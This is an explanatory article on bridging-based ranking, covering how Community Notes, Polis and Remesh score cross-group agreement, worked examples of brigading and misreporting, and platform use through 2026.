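# Bridging-based ranking: how it works, how far it resists manipulation, and its use in choosing AI principles

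## What bridging-based ranking is and what problem it addresses

Bridging-based ranking orders statements, posts or notes by the support they get from people who usually disagree with one another. An ordinary poll ranks items by total approvals. A bridging rule uses the same votes twice, first to work out who tends to disagree with whom, and then to give each item a bridging score, which is high when people who disagree on other items approve of this one.

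Most practical experience with bridging-based ranking comes from two systems, Community Notes and Polis. Community Notes, on the social network X (formerly Twitter), lets volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and shows only the notes that raters with differing outlooks find helpful. Polis, an open-source tool for public consultation, sorts participants who vote alike into opinion groups and picks out the statements that have support in every group. A newer use is choosing the written principles of AI systems, where it matters whether an organised minority can vote in its own principles.

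### Why a plain count is easy to capture

When total votes decide the outcome, the side with the most accounts wins. Organised voting by a group that wants to push a statement up or down is called brigading. A brigade may consist of real people who believe every vote they cast, or of fake accounts, which one person or organisation controls and presents as separate people. Misreporting means voting against one's own opinion in order to change the result. It is distinct from brigading, because a single voter can do it alone and the members of a brigade may all be voting sincerely.

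Requiring a higher share of approval does not remove the difficulty, as Twitter found with Birdwatch, the pilot that became Community Notes. At first Birdwatch accepted a note if at least 84% of its ratings were "helpful". The paper *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022), in which Twitter's own staff described the replacement for this rule, noted that outside researchers had already identified the rule as vulnerable to coordinated abuse. The rule ignored who the raters were, and a note needed only five ratings to receive a status, so five friends could have got a note accepted before anyone else rated it. A small hostile group also had a great deal of power to block notes, because each "not helpful" rating took more than five "helpful" ones to offset.

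Publishing both the ratings and the scoring code, as Twitter had decided to do, would have made a simple vote count even easier to manipulate, because an attacker could work out in advance exactly how many votes a result would take. In a November 2024 interview with the project's designers, Jay Baxter, who led the machine-learning work, gives this as a reason the team could not simply add up the votes (Baxter, Coleman and colleagues, *The Making of Community Notes*).

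### A worked example

Suppose 100 people vote on two statements in a consultation, 70 of them from opinion group A and 30 from group B. Statement P is approved by 65 members of A and none of B. Statement Q is approved by 35 members of A and 21 of B. P wins on total votes, 65% to 56%.

A simple bridging score multiplies the share of one group that approves by the share of the other that approves. P scores 65/70 × 0/30 = 0, and Q scores 35/70 × 21/30 = 0.35, so Q wins. The product is large only if both shares are large, so near-unanimity in A cannot make up for refusal in B. Polis's score is a product of this kind. Community Notes gets a similar effect without dividing raters into groups, by discounting the support that raters' usual leanings would predict.

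Now suppose that an organiser on P's side adds fifty accounts, all of which land in group A, approve P and reject Q.

| | P: share of all votes | P: product | Q: share of all votes | Q: product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 original voters | 65% | 0 | 56% | 0.35 |
| With 50 extra accounts in A | 77% | 0 | 37% | 0.20 |

In direct brigading, the extra accounts vote openly with their own side. Here, this widens P's lead on the plain count from nine points to about thirty-nine. P's bridging score doesn't improve, because P still has no support in B. But Q's approval within A drops from 35 in 70 to 35 in 120, which lowers its score to about 0.20. If the consultation publishes only statements that score above, say, 0.25, the fifty accounts have kept Q off the list even though most of the original voters approved it. Keeping a widely acceptable statement below the threshold by voting it down is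 called suppression.

The example also makes the product rule look somewhat more resistant to manipulation than it is, because P has no support in B, so its product stays at zero however many accounts are added to A. If just one member of B approves P, the organiser can put P ahead of Q by adding 671 accounts to A, mostly by diluting Q's support there. With three approvals in B, 181 accounts are enough. For comparison, ten extra accounts that approve only Q would be enough to overturn P's original lead on total votes.

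### What "manipulation-resistant" can mean

A voting rule is strategyproof if no voter can ever gain by misreporting their preferences. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s, is an obstacle to designing a bridging rule with this property. It applies to any rule that picks a single outcome without using chance, has at least three possible outcomes, and lets voters hold any order of preference. Every such rule either makes one voter a dictator or sometimes rewards misreporting. Gibbard's version covers every form of ballot, including simple approvals.

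The theorem does not apply to a decision about whether to show one note on its own, because that decision has only two possible outcomes, and a simple majority vote between two outcomes is strategyproof. But neither Community Notes nor Polis treats each item separately. A vote on one item helps to establish where the voter stands, which affects how much her votes count towards the others. The voters are therefore choosing the whole set of top-ranked items, and there are many possible sets.

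People can manipulate a bridging score without fake accounts by misreporting which statements they approve. If we add to the example a third statement, R, which 42 of A's 70 members and 15 members of B approve, its product is 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.30, so it comes second to Q. Since 35 members of A approve Q, at least seven must approve both Q and R. Suppose six of these seven, each with a single account and correctly placed in group A, prefer R and pretend to reject Q. Q's approval in A then falls to 29 in 70 and its product to 0.29, so R wins.

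"Manipulation-resistant" therefore means that manipulation is difficult, not impossible, and the difficulty depends heavily on what the manipulator wants. In the example, promoting a one-sided statement takes hundreds of accounts or is impossible, while six votes are enough to displace the front runner. The difficulty also depends on whether the extra accounts vote openly with their own side, as they do here, or first pose as members of the other side.

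### Where the idea came from

Bridging-based ranking was practiced before it had that name. Participedia's *Polis* (2023), an entry in an online encyclopedia of public participation, traces Polis to the Iranian protests of 2009–2010 and Occupy Wall Street in 2011, when large crowds had no good way to deliberate together. The makers of Polis released the code as open source in 2016 after requests from the Taiwanese government. The core measure in Polis is group-informed consensus, calculated by multiplying together a statement's agreement rates in all opinion groups.

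According to Baxter and colleagues, Twitter developed the plan for Birdwatch at the end of 2019 because it was dissatisfied with the two usual ways of dealing with false posts, staff decisions and partnerships with professional media organisations. Both were slow and neither could cover much. The bigger problem was that many users did not want a technology or media company to decide what was misleading. The pilot opened in January 2021 to 500 people, on a separate site, with the 84% rule and no bridging algorithm. After 45 weeks, 2,558 authors had written 15,368 notes. Wojcik and colleagues used the ratings of those notes to develop and compare several families of scoring rules, including variants of PageRank, Google's method of weighting search results. A bridging rule did best in their tests, and Twitter extended the system to the whole United States in October 2022 and to the rest of the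 world that December.

The term appeared in May 2022, in a report for Harvard's Belfer Center by the technology researcher Aviv Ovadya (Ovadya (2022), in *Bridging-Based Ranking*). Ovadya gave Birdwatch, Polis and Remesh as existing examples; the United Nations had used Remesh to look for shared views in Libya. He thought Facebook had probably begun to experiment with ranking comments by the positive reactions they drew from a diverse audience. Wojcik and colleagues, who had developed their algorithm at about the same time, adopted the new term for it. In 2023 Ovadya and Luke Thorburn set out a more general framework, in which bridging is a property that any system for directing attention can have to varying degrees, whether the system is a social media feed, a consultation tool or a human facilitator running a meeting. Approval from people who normally disagree is one of several signals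 of this property.

### Two aims that are easy to confuse

Ovadya proposed bridging-based ranking to reduce division. He argued that attention brings money, power and status, so people will produce more of whatever a platform ranks highly. Most large platforms rank by engagement, meaning clicks, comments and time spent. Because people attend to threats and outrage, engagement ranking rewards those who supply them, including politicians and journalists. Bridging-based ranking instead rewards posts that draw positive reactions across a divide. Of two articles on immigration, for instance, it would favour the one that helps opposing sides understand each other, even if the other would keep readers on the site longer. Ovadya did not think a chronological feed would solve the problem, because it rewards whoever posts most. He also thought that letting users choose their own ranking would do little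 to change what producers have reason to make.

One objection to this aim is that democracies need conflict. A ranking that favours what everybody can accept may hold back activism, and Ovadya concedes that a heavy-handed version could stifle the democratic process. He answers that designers must learn to tell constructive from destructive conflict, but leaves how to do so to further research.

Ovadya gives platforms four reasons to adopt bridging: a better brand, less pressure from regulators, possible gains in long-run engagement, and lower moderation costs. His case does not include the separate claim that bridging resists gaming, such as organised voting. When he and Thorburn addressed gaming in 2023, they expected adversaries to use fake accounts against bridging systems, and left open whether these systems would be more or less vulnerable than existing ones.

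The people who run note systems have been more confident. Baxter calls "natural manipulation resistance" a benefit of the algorithm, though by his account the team simulated only some attacks and relied mostly on ratings from real contributors. X tells its users that Community Notes "is not a popularity contest". Meta's *Testing Begins for Community Notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads* (2025) goes further and presents requiring agreement between people who differ as a safeguard against organised campaigns, without describing any test of it. The P and Q example supports part of this claim, since votes from one side alone do little to promote that side's favourite, but it does not support the idea that organised voting is harmless.

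A score's resistance to manipulation is poor evidence that it builds mutual understanding, and vice versa. A puppy video may please every camp and so earn a high score that an organized group would struggle to get for its own material, yet leave political hostility unchanged. Conversely, a score might greatly improve mutual understanding until someone has a motive to manipulate it. A finding that readers of all parties like the notes they see is evidence of how broadly the notes appeal, but only very indirect evidence of what a determined group of raters could do.

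### Where platforms use it in 2026

X still runs Community Notes, and AI now writes some of the notes. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, published in June 2026, examines seven months of these AI-written notes. *X will DM users about Community Notes updates* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Elon Musk announced in July that X would send users direct messages about note updates, something the platform appeared to do already.

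Meta started its notes system with X's open-source algorithm. It ended its third-party fact-checking programme in the United States in April 2025, when notes began appearing on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. According to the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, Meta's version combines separate measures of "helpfulness" and "consensus" into one score. Contributors must submit ten ratings before any of them count towards a note's helpfulness, according to Meta's explanatory page, *Community Notes*. In September 2026 the page still listed the United States as the only country with a full launch, but it had added tests in sixteen Latin American countries, including Mexico, Argentina and Venezuela. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta expands Community Notes to Latin America*, treats this as official confirmation of the expansion. People in those countries can sign up as contributors,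 but Meta will not publish their notes or end fact-checking there until it is satisfied that the system works.

TikTok announced Footnotes, a feature of the same type, in 2025. Engadget's *TikTok is adding Footnotes, its take on Community Notes* reported that the company would write its own bridging algorithm and, unlike Meta, keep its fact-checking partners.

Readers see only a small share of the notes that contributors write. Engadget's *Meta tests letting anyone rate Community Notes* reported Meta's own figures from September 2025, when it had more than 70,000 contributors and 15,000 notes and had published 6% of the notes, or roughly 900. On X, about one in ten notes becomes visible, according to Mündges (2026) in *Community Notes Alone Won't Beat Disinformation*. Mündges argues on behalf of European fact-checkers, who have an interest in the matter. He blames the agreement requirement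 itself, which he says lets partisans block accurate notes. Baxter considers the selectivity a virtue because not every proposed note is accurate or well written.

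## How Community Notes scores a note

X uses a statistical model to estimate each Community Notes rater's point of view from their past ratings, without asking about their politics or keeping a list of opposing camps. The same model produces the score that determines whether a note appears.

### From a proposed note to a set of ratings

According to Wojcik and colleagues, a Twitter user who wanted to join the pilot in 2021 needed a phone number from a trusted American carrier, two-factor authentication and a year without breaking the platform's rules. X's later conditions were similar: an account more than six months old, a verified phone number and no violations. New contributors can only rate notes. They earn the right to write them through their ratings, and lose it if other contributors keep finding their notes unhelpful. By March 2025, about 1.15 million people had signed up and 405,000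 could write notes, according to an analysis of X's public data in *Algorithmic resolution of crowd-sourced moderation on X in polarized settings across countries* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025).

At first only contributors can see a proposed note. They can rate it "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", which the scoring code converts to 1, 0.5 and 0. Contributors choose which notes they rate. In the pilot, most of them rated notes they came across while using Twitter normally, so followers of a post's author were more likely than other contributors to rate the notes on it. The raters of any one note are therefore not a random sample, and a simple average of their ratings would depend partly on which contributors happened to rate it.

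The model leaves out notes with fewer than five ratings and raters with fewer than ten, because it cannot estimate anything reliably from so few ratings. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 28.9% of contributors had rated fewer than ten notes.

### The model

Community Notes ratings can be arranged in a table with a row for each rater and a column for each note. Nearly all the cells are empty, because even a busy contributor rates only a tiny share of the notes. Matrix factorisation gives each row and column a few numbers and predicts each cell from them. Film services have used it to predict how customers would rate films they have not seen. Community Notes fits the model to the ratings people have given, then scores each note by one of the fitted numbers rather than using the predicted ratings.

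The model predicts a rating as follows:

predicted rating = global average + rater leniency + note intercept + (rater position × note position)

In symbols, for rater u and note n, this is r̂ᵤₙ = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ.

- The global average, μ, is one number for the whole system. It reflects how readily contributors in general rate notes helpful.
- Rater leniency, iᵤ, is higher for people who rate most notes helpful, so their approval says less about any particular note.
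- The rater position, fᵤ, and the note position, fₙ, place raters and notes on the same line of disagreement. Their product is positive when both are on the same side of zero. For a note at −0.8, it adds 0.4 to the predicted rating of someone at −0.5 and subtracts 0.4 from that of someone at +0.5.
- The note intercept, iₙ, is the support that the other terms leave unexplained. It is the note's bridging score.

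Nobody defines the line of disagreement in advance. X fits all these numbers together, choosing the values that make the following total, summed over every rating r, as small as possible:

(r − r̂)² + 0.15 × (μ² + iᵤ² + iₙ²) + 0.03 × (fᵤ² + fₙ²)

The first part is the squared error of the prediction. The other two are penalties that keep the fitted numbers near zero unless larger values reduce the error enough to outweigh the penalty. The weights, 0.15 and 0.03, are the ones Wojcik and colleagues used in 2022.

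Under the basic display rule, a note appears if its intercept is above 0.40 and its position lies between −0.5 and 0.5. In the 2022 design, a note with an intercept of −0.08 or less was marked "not helpful", and notes in between stayed at "needs more ratings". The core of this design has lasted. In *Gaming Consensus*, Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), four of whom work on Community Notes at X, give the same formula and form of penalty, with a threshold that is "typically" 0.40. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), who ran X's published code, also give the limit on note position. The test for "not helpful" has become more cautious. By March 2025, according to its ranking documentation, Community Notes compared the bound with the upper end of a confidence range for the intercept rather than its single best estimate.

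### A worked example

Suppose the global average is 0.17, every rater's leniency is 0, and two camps of raters sit at −0.5 and +0.5. This example leaves out the penalties for now. If everybody rates a note helpful, the model must predict 1 for both camps. A note position of 0 and an intercept of 0.83 do this exactly, since 0.17 + 0.83 = 1.

Now suppose that the −0.5 camp rates the note helpful and the +0.5 camp rates it not helpful. The model has to satisfy two equations:

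0.17 + intercept − 0.5 × note position = 1

0.17 + intercept + 0.5 × note position = 0

Adding them gives an intercept of 0.33, and subtracting them gives a note position of −1. The note fails both parts of the display rule.

Without penalties, and with the camps at these positions, the intercept is the average of the two camps' mean ratings, minus 0.17, and the note position is the gap between those means. Neither depends on how many people are in each camp.

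The last column of the table puts the penalties back, with the raters' numbers and the global average held fixed.

| "Helpful" ratings at −0.5 | "Helpful" ratings at +0.5 | Share "helpful" | Intercept without penalties | Note position without penalties | Intercept with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 100% | 0.83 | 0 | 0.72 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 50% | 0.33 | −1 | 0.29 |
| 12 of 12 | 0 of 4 | 75% | 0.33 | −1 | 0.31 |
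| 120 of 120 | 0 of 4 | 97% | 0.33 | −1 | 0.33 |
| 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 75% | 0.58 | −0.30 | 0.50 |

The third and fifth notes have the same share of "helpful" ratings, but only the fifth appears. The fourth would have easily passed Birdwatch's old 84% rule. With penalties, the number of raters makes a slight difference, but 120 supporters on one side still can't raise the note's score to 0.40 against four opponents on the other.

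The global average of 0.17 is an illustrative value. It can be well below the share of ratings that are "helpful", which Selvam and colleagues put at 59.7%, because the total penalty is smaller when a general tendency to approve is spread across the global average, the raters' leniency and the notes' intercepts than when it is all assigned to one of them. Raters' leniency also affects a note's intercept. If every rater in the example had a leniency of 0.2, the unanimous note's intercept without penalties would fall from 0.83 to 0.63.

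### Why the penalties are unequal

The heavier penalty on the intercept matters most when only one camp rates the note. Suppose every rater is at −0.5 and approves of the note. Without penalties, an intercept of 0.83 with a note position of 0 fits the ratings perfectly, and so does an intercept of 0.33 with a position of −1. Explaining the support by the note's position incurs a smaller penalty, so the intercept comes out at about 0.35 and the note stays hidden. If both penalties were 0.03, the intercept would be about 0.65, the position would be within the limits, and one camp could publish a note without any rating from the other.

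Wojcik and colleagues made the intercept penalty five times larger because they thought showing a poor note, which could harm the community and Twitter's reputation, was worse than missing a good one. The low publication rate is partly a result of this choice. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti criticize X on this point, arguing that it decides how much divisive material goes without a note when it sets the threshold and the strength of the penalties.

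The limit on note position blocks some notes that pass the intercept threshold. If all the raters are at −0.2 and all approve, the penalised intercept is about 0.61, well above the threshold, because the position term explains little of the approval when raters are so near the centre. But the note's position is about −0.61, which is outside the limit, so the note does not appear. A note with unanimous support from raters at −0.1 would pass both tests, so a sufficiently moderate group can meet the basic rule without approval from the other side.

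### The rater filter

X fits the model twice. The first fit gives every note a provisional status. X then drops raters whose judgements differ too often from these statuses and fits the model again to the remaining ratings.

A rater's score is the share of her "valid" ratings that match the note's status. Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores*, a page of X's documentation in its 2024 version, sets the minimum score at 0.66, as the 2022 design did. A rater with six matches in nine valid ratings scores 0.67, so the second fit includes her ratings. With five matches she scores 0.56, and the second fit ignores all her ratings. The documentation adds a penalty that subtracts ten from a rater's number of matches for each "helpful" rating she gives to a note that raters across the divide strongly agree is harassment or abuse. One such rating is enough to exclude almost anyone.

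To be valid, a rating must come within 48 hours of the note's creation and before the note first receives a status. Otherwise a contributor could earn a perfect record by copying the known results of old notes. The note must also have ended up as helpful or not helpful, so voting with her own camp on a note that never gets a status doesn't hurt a contributor's record. Under a separate filter, people who write notes need at least five helpful notes for every unhelpful one, and an average intercept of at least 0.05, for their ratings to count in the second fit.

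In the pilot data, these filters removed about half of the raters and half of the ratings. Their weakness is that they judge each rater by agreement with an outcome that other raters produce. They therefore can't distinguish a careful contributor who is often right when most people are wrong from a careless one. They also give raters a reason to predict how a note will do rather than say whether it helps. In simulations by Truong and colleagues, the filters stop working once enough raters misbehave together.

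After the model adjusts for raters' positions, everyone who passes the filter has equal influence on the estimate of a note's quality. A rater who scores 0.67 counts as much as one who scores 0.95. In *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) argue that this equal weighting slows agreement and leaves the estimate open to noisy or strategic raters. They propose a modified model intended to need fewer ratings and be harder to manipulate.

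### Why one dimension, and what it misses

The model could place each rater on several dimensions, one for each line of disagreement. Twitter used only one in 2022 because the median note had four ratings, and a model with too many parameters would have fitted noise. Adding a second dimension reduced the typical error on ratings held back for testing only from 0.076 to 0.073, and made the results harder to interpret and reproduce. Wojcik and colleagues expected to add dimensions as the number of contributors grew. By January 2025 the system had collected 126.9 million ratings, compared with about 160,000 in the pilot data. X still used one dimension, "for practical reasons" according to Selvam and colleagues.

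The single line on which notes are placed captures much of the political divide in many countries. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti estimated the political positions of X accounts in thirteen countries from the members of parliament they follow. They then tested how well an account's position on its country's main political divide predicts whether notes on its posts fall above or below zero. The average score was 0.81, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and scores ranged from 0.73 in Israel to 0.85 in Poland. In the United States, the line roughly separates left from right. About 95% of the notes on posts by Republican members of Congress were below zero, and almost 95% of those on posts by Democratic members were above it.

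That is reassuring, because Twitter had developed and tested the system only in the United States. But in Japan and Brazil, the line also reflects attitudes to elites and institutions. If a country has two serious divides, a single line can represent only one of them or a blend of the two.

In the worked example, suppose that 70% of raters in each camp distrust official institutions, and that a note pleases all of those people and no one else. Both camps then have a mean rating of 0.7, so the note's position is 0. Its intercept is 0.53, or 0.46 with penalties, which is high enough for the note to appear. The note has even support along the line that the model tracks, but only one side supports it along the second line, trust in institutions. A bridging rule should discount this one-sided support, but the score would not reveal it.

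### Why public code and data called for resistance to manipulation

X publishes the ratings and the scoring code, so anyone can run the model to estimate each rater's position and each note's distance from the threshold. X waits 48 hours before releasing ratings, which stops people from copying results as they happen but does not hide how the scoring works.

The designers also chose not to correct bad results by hand, which is the usual remedy. In their interview, Baxter and colleagues say that X has no button for promoting or demoting a note, and that they have never changed the status of an individual one. They can switch the system off if it goes wrong, but they will not overrule it on individual notes, except to remove one that breaks the platform's rules. They want outsiders to be able to reproduce every decision. X therefore relies on the scoring rule, and any safeguards it adds, for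 work that moderators do elsewhere.

Openness also limited the data the team could use. A platform can guess who disagrees with whom from likes and reposts, but Twitter had decided that the algorithm should run entirely on public data, so the team used only contributions to Community Notes. Baxter sees this as an advantage because ratings decide which notes appear, which gives people a reason to rate according to their real views. The argument is fair for ordinary contributors, but someone who badly wants a particular note to appear has the same reason to rate dishonestly.

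The team wanted a scoring method that resisted manipulation and also chose notes that inform people and that readers of both parties find helpful. It compared candidate methods in survey experiments on Twitter users. In December 2021, 7,387 people saw misleading tweets, some with a note and some without. Notes chosen by the old 84% rule made people 22% less likely to agree with the tweet, and notes chosen by matrix factorisation made them 41% less likely. Republicans rated the notes chosen by matrix factorisation about ten percentage points more helpful than those chosen by simpler rules, and Democrats rated them about three points more helpful.

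The team used this survey to choose the rule, so the 41% figure is probably too high. A second survey of 15,935 people in April 2022 found an effect of about 26%. It included notes that scored too low to be displayed, which may explain part of the drop, but it did not retest the old rule. The surveys support choosing a bridging rule for the quality of the notes it selects, but they provide no evidence that it resists attack. Selvam and colleagues have since found that a "not helpful" rating can occasionally raise a note's score, which is not obvious from the display rule.

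### How many notes appear, and how quickly

By January 2025 contributors had written 1.85 million notes. According to Selvam and colleagues, 7.9% had the status "helpful", 4.0% "not helpful" and 88.1% "needs more ratings". The last label covers notes that hardly anybody has rated, but it is a little misleading for notes that already have plenty of ratings from camps that disagree, because more ratings of the same kind would not change their status.

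Other counts differ mainly because they leave out different notes. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti put the share at about 12% in March 2025, but they left out notes arguing that a post needs no correction, which X never intends to display, and counted only those that call a post misleading. According to Truong and colleagues, the share of notes reaching "helpful" peaked at 13.1% in March 2024 and fell to 8.2% by May 2025. The newest figure comes from a searchable database of notes described in Social Media Lab's *About the NoteTracker Dashboard*. In mid-2026 it listed 2,181,993 notes, 10.9% of them visible on X. Because the database is a selection accumulated over years, this figure does not show that the decline has reversed.

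The share of notes that become visible varies widely by subject. In the United States, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 39% of notes about scams, fraud and impersonation became visible, compared with 6.0% of notes about presidential candidates and parties and 5.5% of notes about the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. Posts by well-known partisans rarely get a visible note, even when someone proposes one. Among posts with a proposed note, about 3% of Elon Musk's and less than 0.1% of those from Kamala Harris's campaign account ended up with a visible one.

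Bouchaud and Ramaciotti conclude that the system fails by design on the most polarising material, and that this matters most during elections. Keith Coleman, who leads the product at X, argues that a correct note isn't worth showing if half its readers will think it unfair. He says it wouldn't inform them and could make them trust the system less. He also points out that most of the notes people see are about contentious politics. Both sides can be right about this, because contributors write so many notes about politics that many are shown even if the success rate is low. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti disagree with Coleman over whether a correct note that persuades only one side does any good, and the scoring rule assumes it doesn't.

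Notes appear faster than they did in the pilot, when they took several days. For notes that became visible between January and March 2025, the median delay was 4 hours 47 minutes after the note was written and 15 hours 17 minutes after the post was published. Much of the wait therefore comes before anyone has written the note that appears. Truong and colleagues cite an average delay of 26 hours, which is longer than the medians because a minority of notes take days.

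Some of the delay is deliberate. Early notes often appeared and then vanished as more ratings came in, so X makes every note wait at least 30 minutes to collect further ratings. If a separate model predicts that a note will lose its "helpful" status, the wait can last up to 180 minutes more, according to the March 2025 Community Notes documentation. The main model still decides the final status.

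Whether a delay of hours is too long depends on how long posts circulate. In the interview with Baxter and colleagues, the interviewer cited research that the typical post gets half of its views in the first 79 minutes. Baxter replied that the typical post gets little attention, and that posts popular enough to attract notes circulate for much longer, often up to a day by Coleman's estimate. X also sends the note to people who engaged with the post before the note appeared. And when contributors write a note about an image or video, X can attach it within minutes to other posts that use it, which figures for individual notes often leave out. These replies are reasonable, but a median delay of 15 hours is still most of the day that Coleman estimates such posts often circulate. In November 2025 X announced a pilot of a new way of aggregating ratings. Researchers whose submission the Oversight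 Board (2025) published that December attribute the pilot to public criticism of slow notes.

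## How Polis, Remesh and newer measures score agreement across groups

Unlike Community Notes, Polis and Remesh divide participants into groups and score a statement by the share of each group that agrees with it. These scores are easier to explain, because anyone can see that, for example, half of one group and 70% of the other agreed. But they depend on how participants are divided.

### How Polis sorts people into opinion groups

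A Polis conversation starts with a prompt and often a few statements from the organisers. Participants see one statement at a time and respond "agree", "disagree" or "pass". They can also write statements for others to vote on, and moderators may remove these statements. *Polis: Scaling Deliberation by Mapping High Dimensional Opinion Spaces* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021), co-written by the tool's developers, describes how Polis processes the votes.

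Polis records votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. "Agree" counts as +1, "disagree" as −1 and "pass" as 0. Polis leaves out anybody who has voted on fewer than seven statements, a cut-off that its developers admit is somewhat arbitrary.

Most participants see only some of the statements, so the table has many gaps. Polis fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. If 60 people agreed with a statement, 20 disagreed and 20 passed, everyone who has not voted on it gets a value of 0.4.

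Polis then turns this table into a two-dimensional map. It uses principal components analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the two directions along which participants' votes vary most, and plots each participant along them. The filled-in averages pull people with few votes towards the centre. To correct for this, Polis multiplies each person's position by √(C/Cₚ), where C is the number of statements and Cₚ is the number that person has voted on. For someone who has voted on 25 of 100 statements, this doubles their distance from the centre.

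Polis then applies k-means clustering to the map. This method assigns each participant to the nearest of K centres, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Polis tries every K from two to five and keeps the one with the best silhouette coefficient, which compares people's distance from their own group with their distance from the others. Polis changes the number of groups only after a new number scores best four times in a row, so that the groups on the screen don't keep changing as votes come in.

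*Opinion Groups*, a page by the Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit behind Polis, says there is no single right way to find the groups. It describes k-means as an old method that detects only a limited range of patterns but gives fairly predictable and readable results.

The treatment of missing votes is weaker. Polis chooses the next statement partly at random, but favours statements that many people agree with, that few pass on, and that help to place participants on the map. It also favours new statements, using a factor that starts at 9 for a statement with no votes, drops to 2 after fifteen votes and then approaches 1. People therefore tend to vote early on the statements that divide participants most, and the correction for having few votes can push them too far from the centre. Small and colleagues themselves call the approach "somewhat ad hoc".

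In a Taiwanese consultation on Uber, the map left out most of the variation in votes. Nearly 2,000 people took part. After moderation and the seven-vote cut-off, 1,238 participants and 98 statements remained, and the participants fell into two groups, for and against Uber. The map's first direction accounted for 22% of the variation and its second for 6.2%, so the groups were based on a map that omitted about 72%. The main division was real enough, and the consultation still found statements that both groups supported, such as one calling on the government to improve taxis until they matched Uber's quality.

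### The product of the agreement rates

Once it has the groups, Polis estimates the agreement rate of each one as

(number who agree + 1) / (number who voted + 2)

and multiplies the rates together. The result is group-informed consensus. Only votes that people actually cast enter the rates, since the filled-in averages serve only to draw the map. A "pass" counts as a vote, so it lowers the rate.

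The added 1 and 2 are pseudo-counts. They set a statement's agreement rate to 1/2 in any group where no one has voted on it, and they stop a handful of votes from producing an extreme score. Suppose two people in each of two groups have voted on a new statement and all four agree. The statement would score a perfect 1 without pseudo-counts, but with them it scores 3/4 × 3/4, or 0.56. It therefore ranks below an established statement that 80 out of 100 voters in each group agree with, which scores 0.63.

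According to The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, the score is meant to let even one small group block a statement if its members are united against it. For example, if three groups have 48, 48 and 4 members, a statement that everyone in the two large groups supports and everyone in the small one rejects scores 49/50 × 49/50 × 1/6, or 0.16. A statement with 75% support in every group scores 0.37. The score therefore protects minorities from the majority, but only those that the clustering places in their own group. If k-means had merged the four dissenters into one of the large groups, they would have had almost no effect on the score.

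The score also depends on the number of groups. Ignoring pseudo-counts, a statement with 80% support in every group scores 0.64 if there are two groups and 0.33 if there are five. A fixed pass mark would therefore become much stricter whenever Polis sorted participants into more groups.

### Remesh takes the lowest rate

On Remesh, participants answer open questions in their own words, then vote on one another's answers. A statement's bridging score is its agreement rate in the group that agrees with it least. This is called max-min agreement because the top-ranked statement is the one with the highest minimum. Organisers usually fix the groups in advance from demographic details that participants give when they join.

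*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes using Remesh with more than 100 peacebuilders between April and July 2024, during the war in Gaza. The groups were Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza. The organisers expected unequal numbers from each side and did not want to turn people away to balance them. They also needed participants to trust that the other side could not tilt the result. The minimum suits these aims because it does not depend on group size. A language model condensed the top-scoring statements into collective ones, and the participants took a final vote on these. Each statement in the published set won at least 84% agreement on every side.

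Remesh also handles missing votes differently, by predicting how each participant would have voted on the statements they did not see and including these predictions in the agreement rates. This becomes risky with many groups. If the organisers also divide people by age, gender and religiosity, a mistaken prediction about one subgroup can eliminate a statement that bridges the main conflict. Konya and colleagues guarded against this by fitting the Community Notes model to the same votes and adding the statements that scored well on it. The final vote was a further safeguard because it used people's real answers to the shortlisted ideas.

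The minimum ignores how far the other groups agree. Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023), in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, acknowledged that it captures only a narrow idea of consensus, and proposed a more flexible score. It gives a group with agreement rate a and population share s the weight

e^(α(b − a)) × s^β

where b is the lowest rate in any group. The larger α is, the more the least agreeable group dominates, and β sets how much group size counts. Suppose that a group with 70% of the population agrees at a rate of 0.9 and a group with 30% at a rate of 0.5. If the weights are scaled to add up to 1, setting α to 0 and β to 1 gives 0.78, the ordinary share of people who agree. With β at 0, an α of 5 gives 0.55, and a very large α gives the minimum, 0.50. The formula leaves open which setting is fairest, and someone has to choose it.

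### Where the product and the minimum disagree

The choice between the minimum and the product makes little difference on many real statements. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026), which uses data from four Polis conversations, reports that the minimum closely tracks the product when there are two groups.

The minimum and the product can still favour different statements when the groups differ in size. Suppose group A has 70 people, group B has 30, and 60 people in total approve a statement. If 42 of them are in A and 18 in B, both groups approve at a rate of 0.6. This split gives the highest possible minimum, 0.6, and a product of 0.36. If 30 are in each group instead, the rates are 3/7 and 1. The product then rises to its highest possible value, about 0.43, and the minimum falls to the same value.

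This is because, for groups of fixed size, the product depends on how many pairs can be formed from one approver in A and one in B. The first case has 42 × 18 = 756 such pairs and the second has 30 × 30 = 900. For a given total number of approvers, the minimum is highest when they are spread in proportion to group size, and the product is highest when each group contains the same number of them. Neither is obviously the correct meaning of "bridging", but the product has an odd consequence. A statement's score can rise when it loses twelve supporters in the larger group and gains twelve in the smaller one, even if this opens a wide gap between the groups' approval rates.

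### The objection to a single division

In *The Structure of Bridging*, Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026) adopt this comparison from the two platforms but criticise both for relying on one division of the participants. A single division may miss other important disagreements, much as the single line in Community Notes can.

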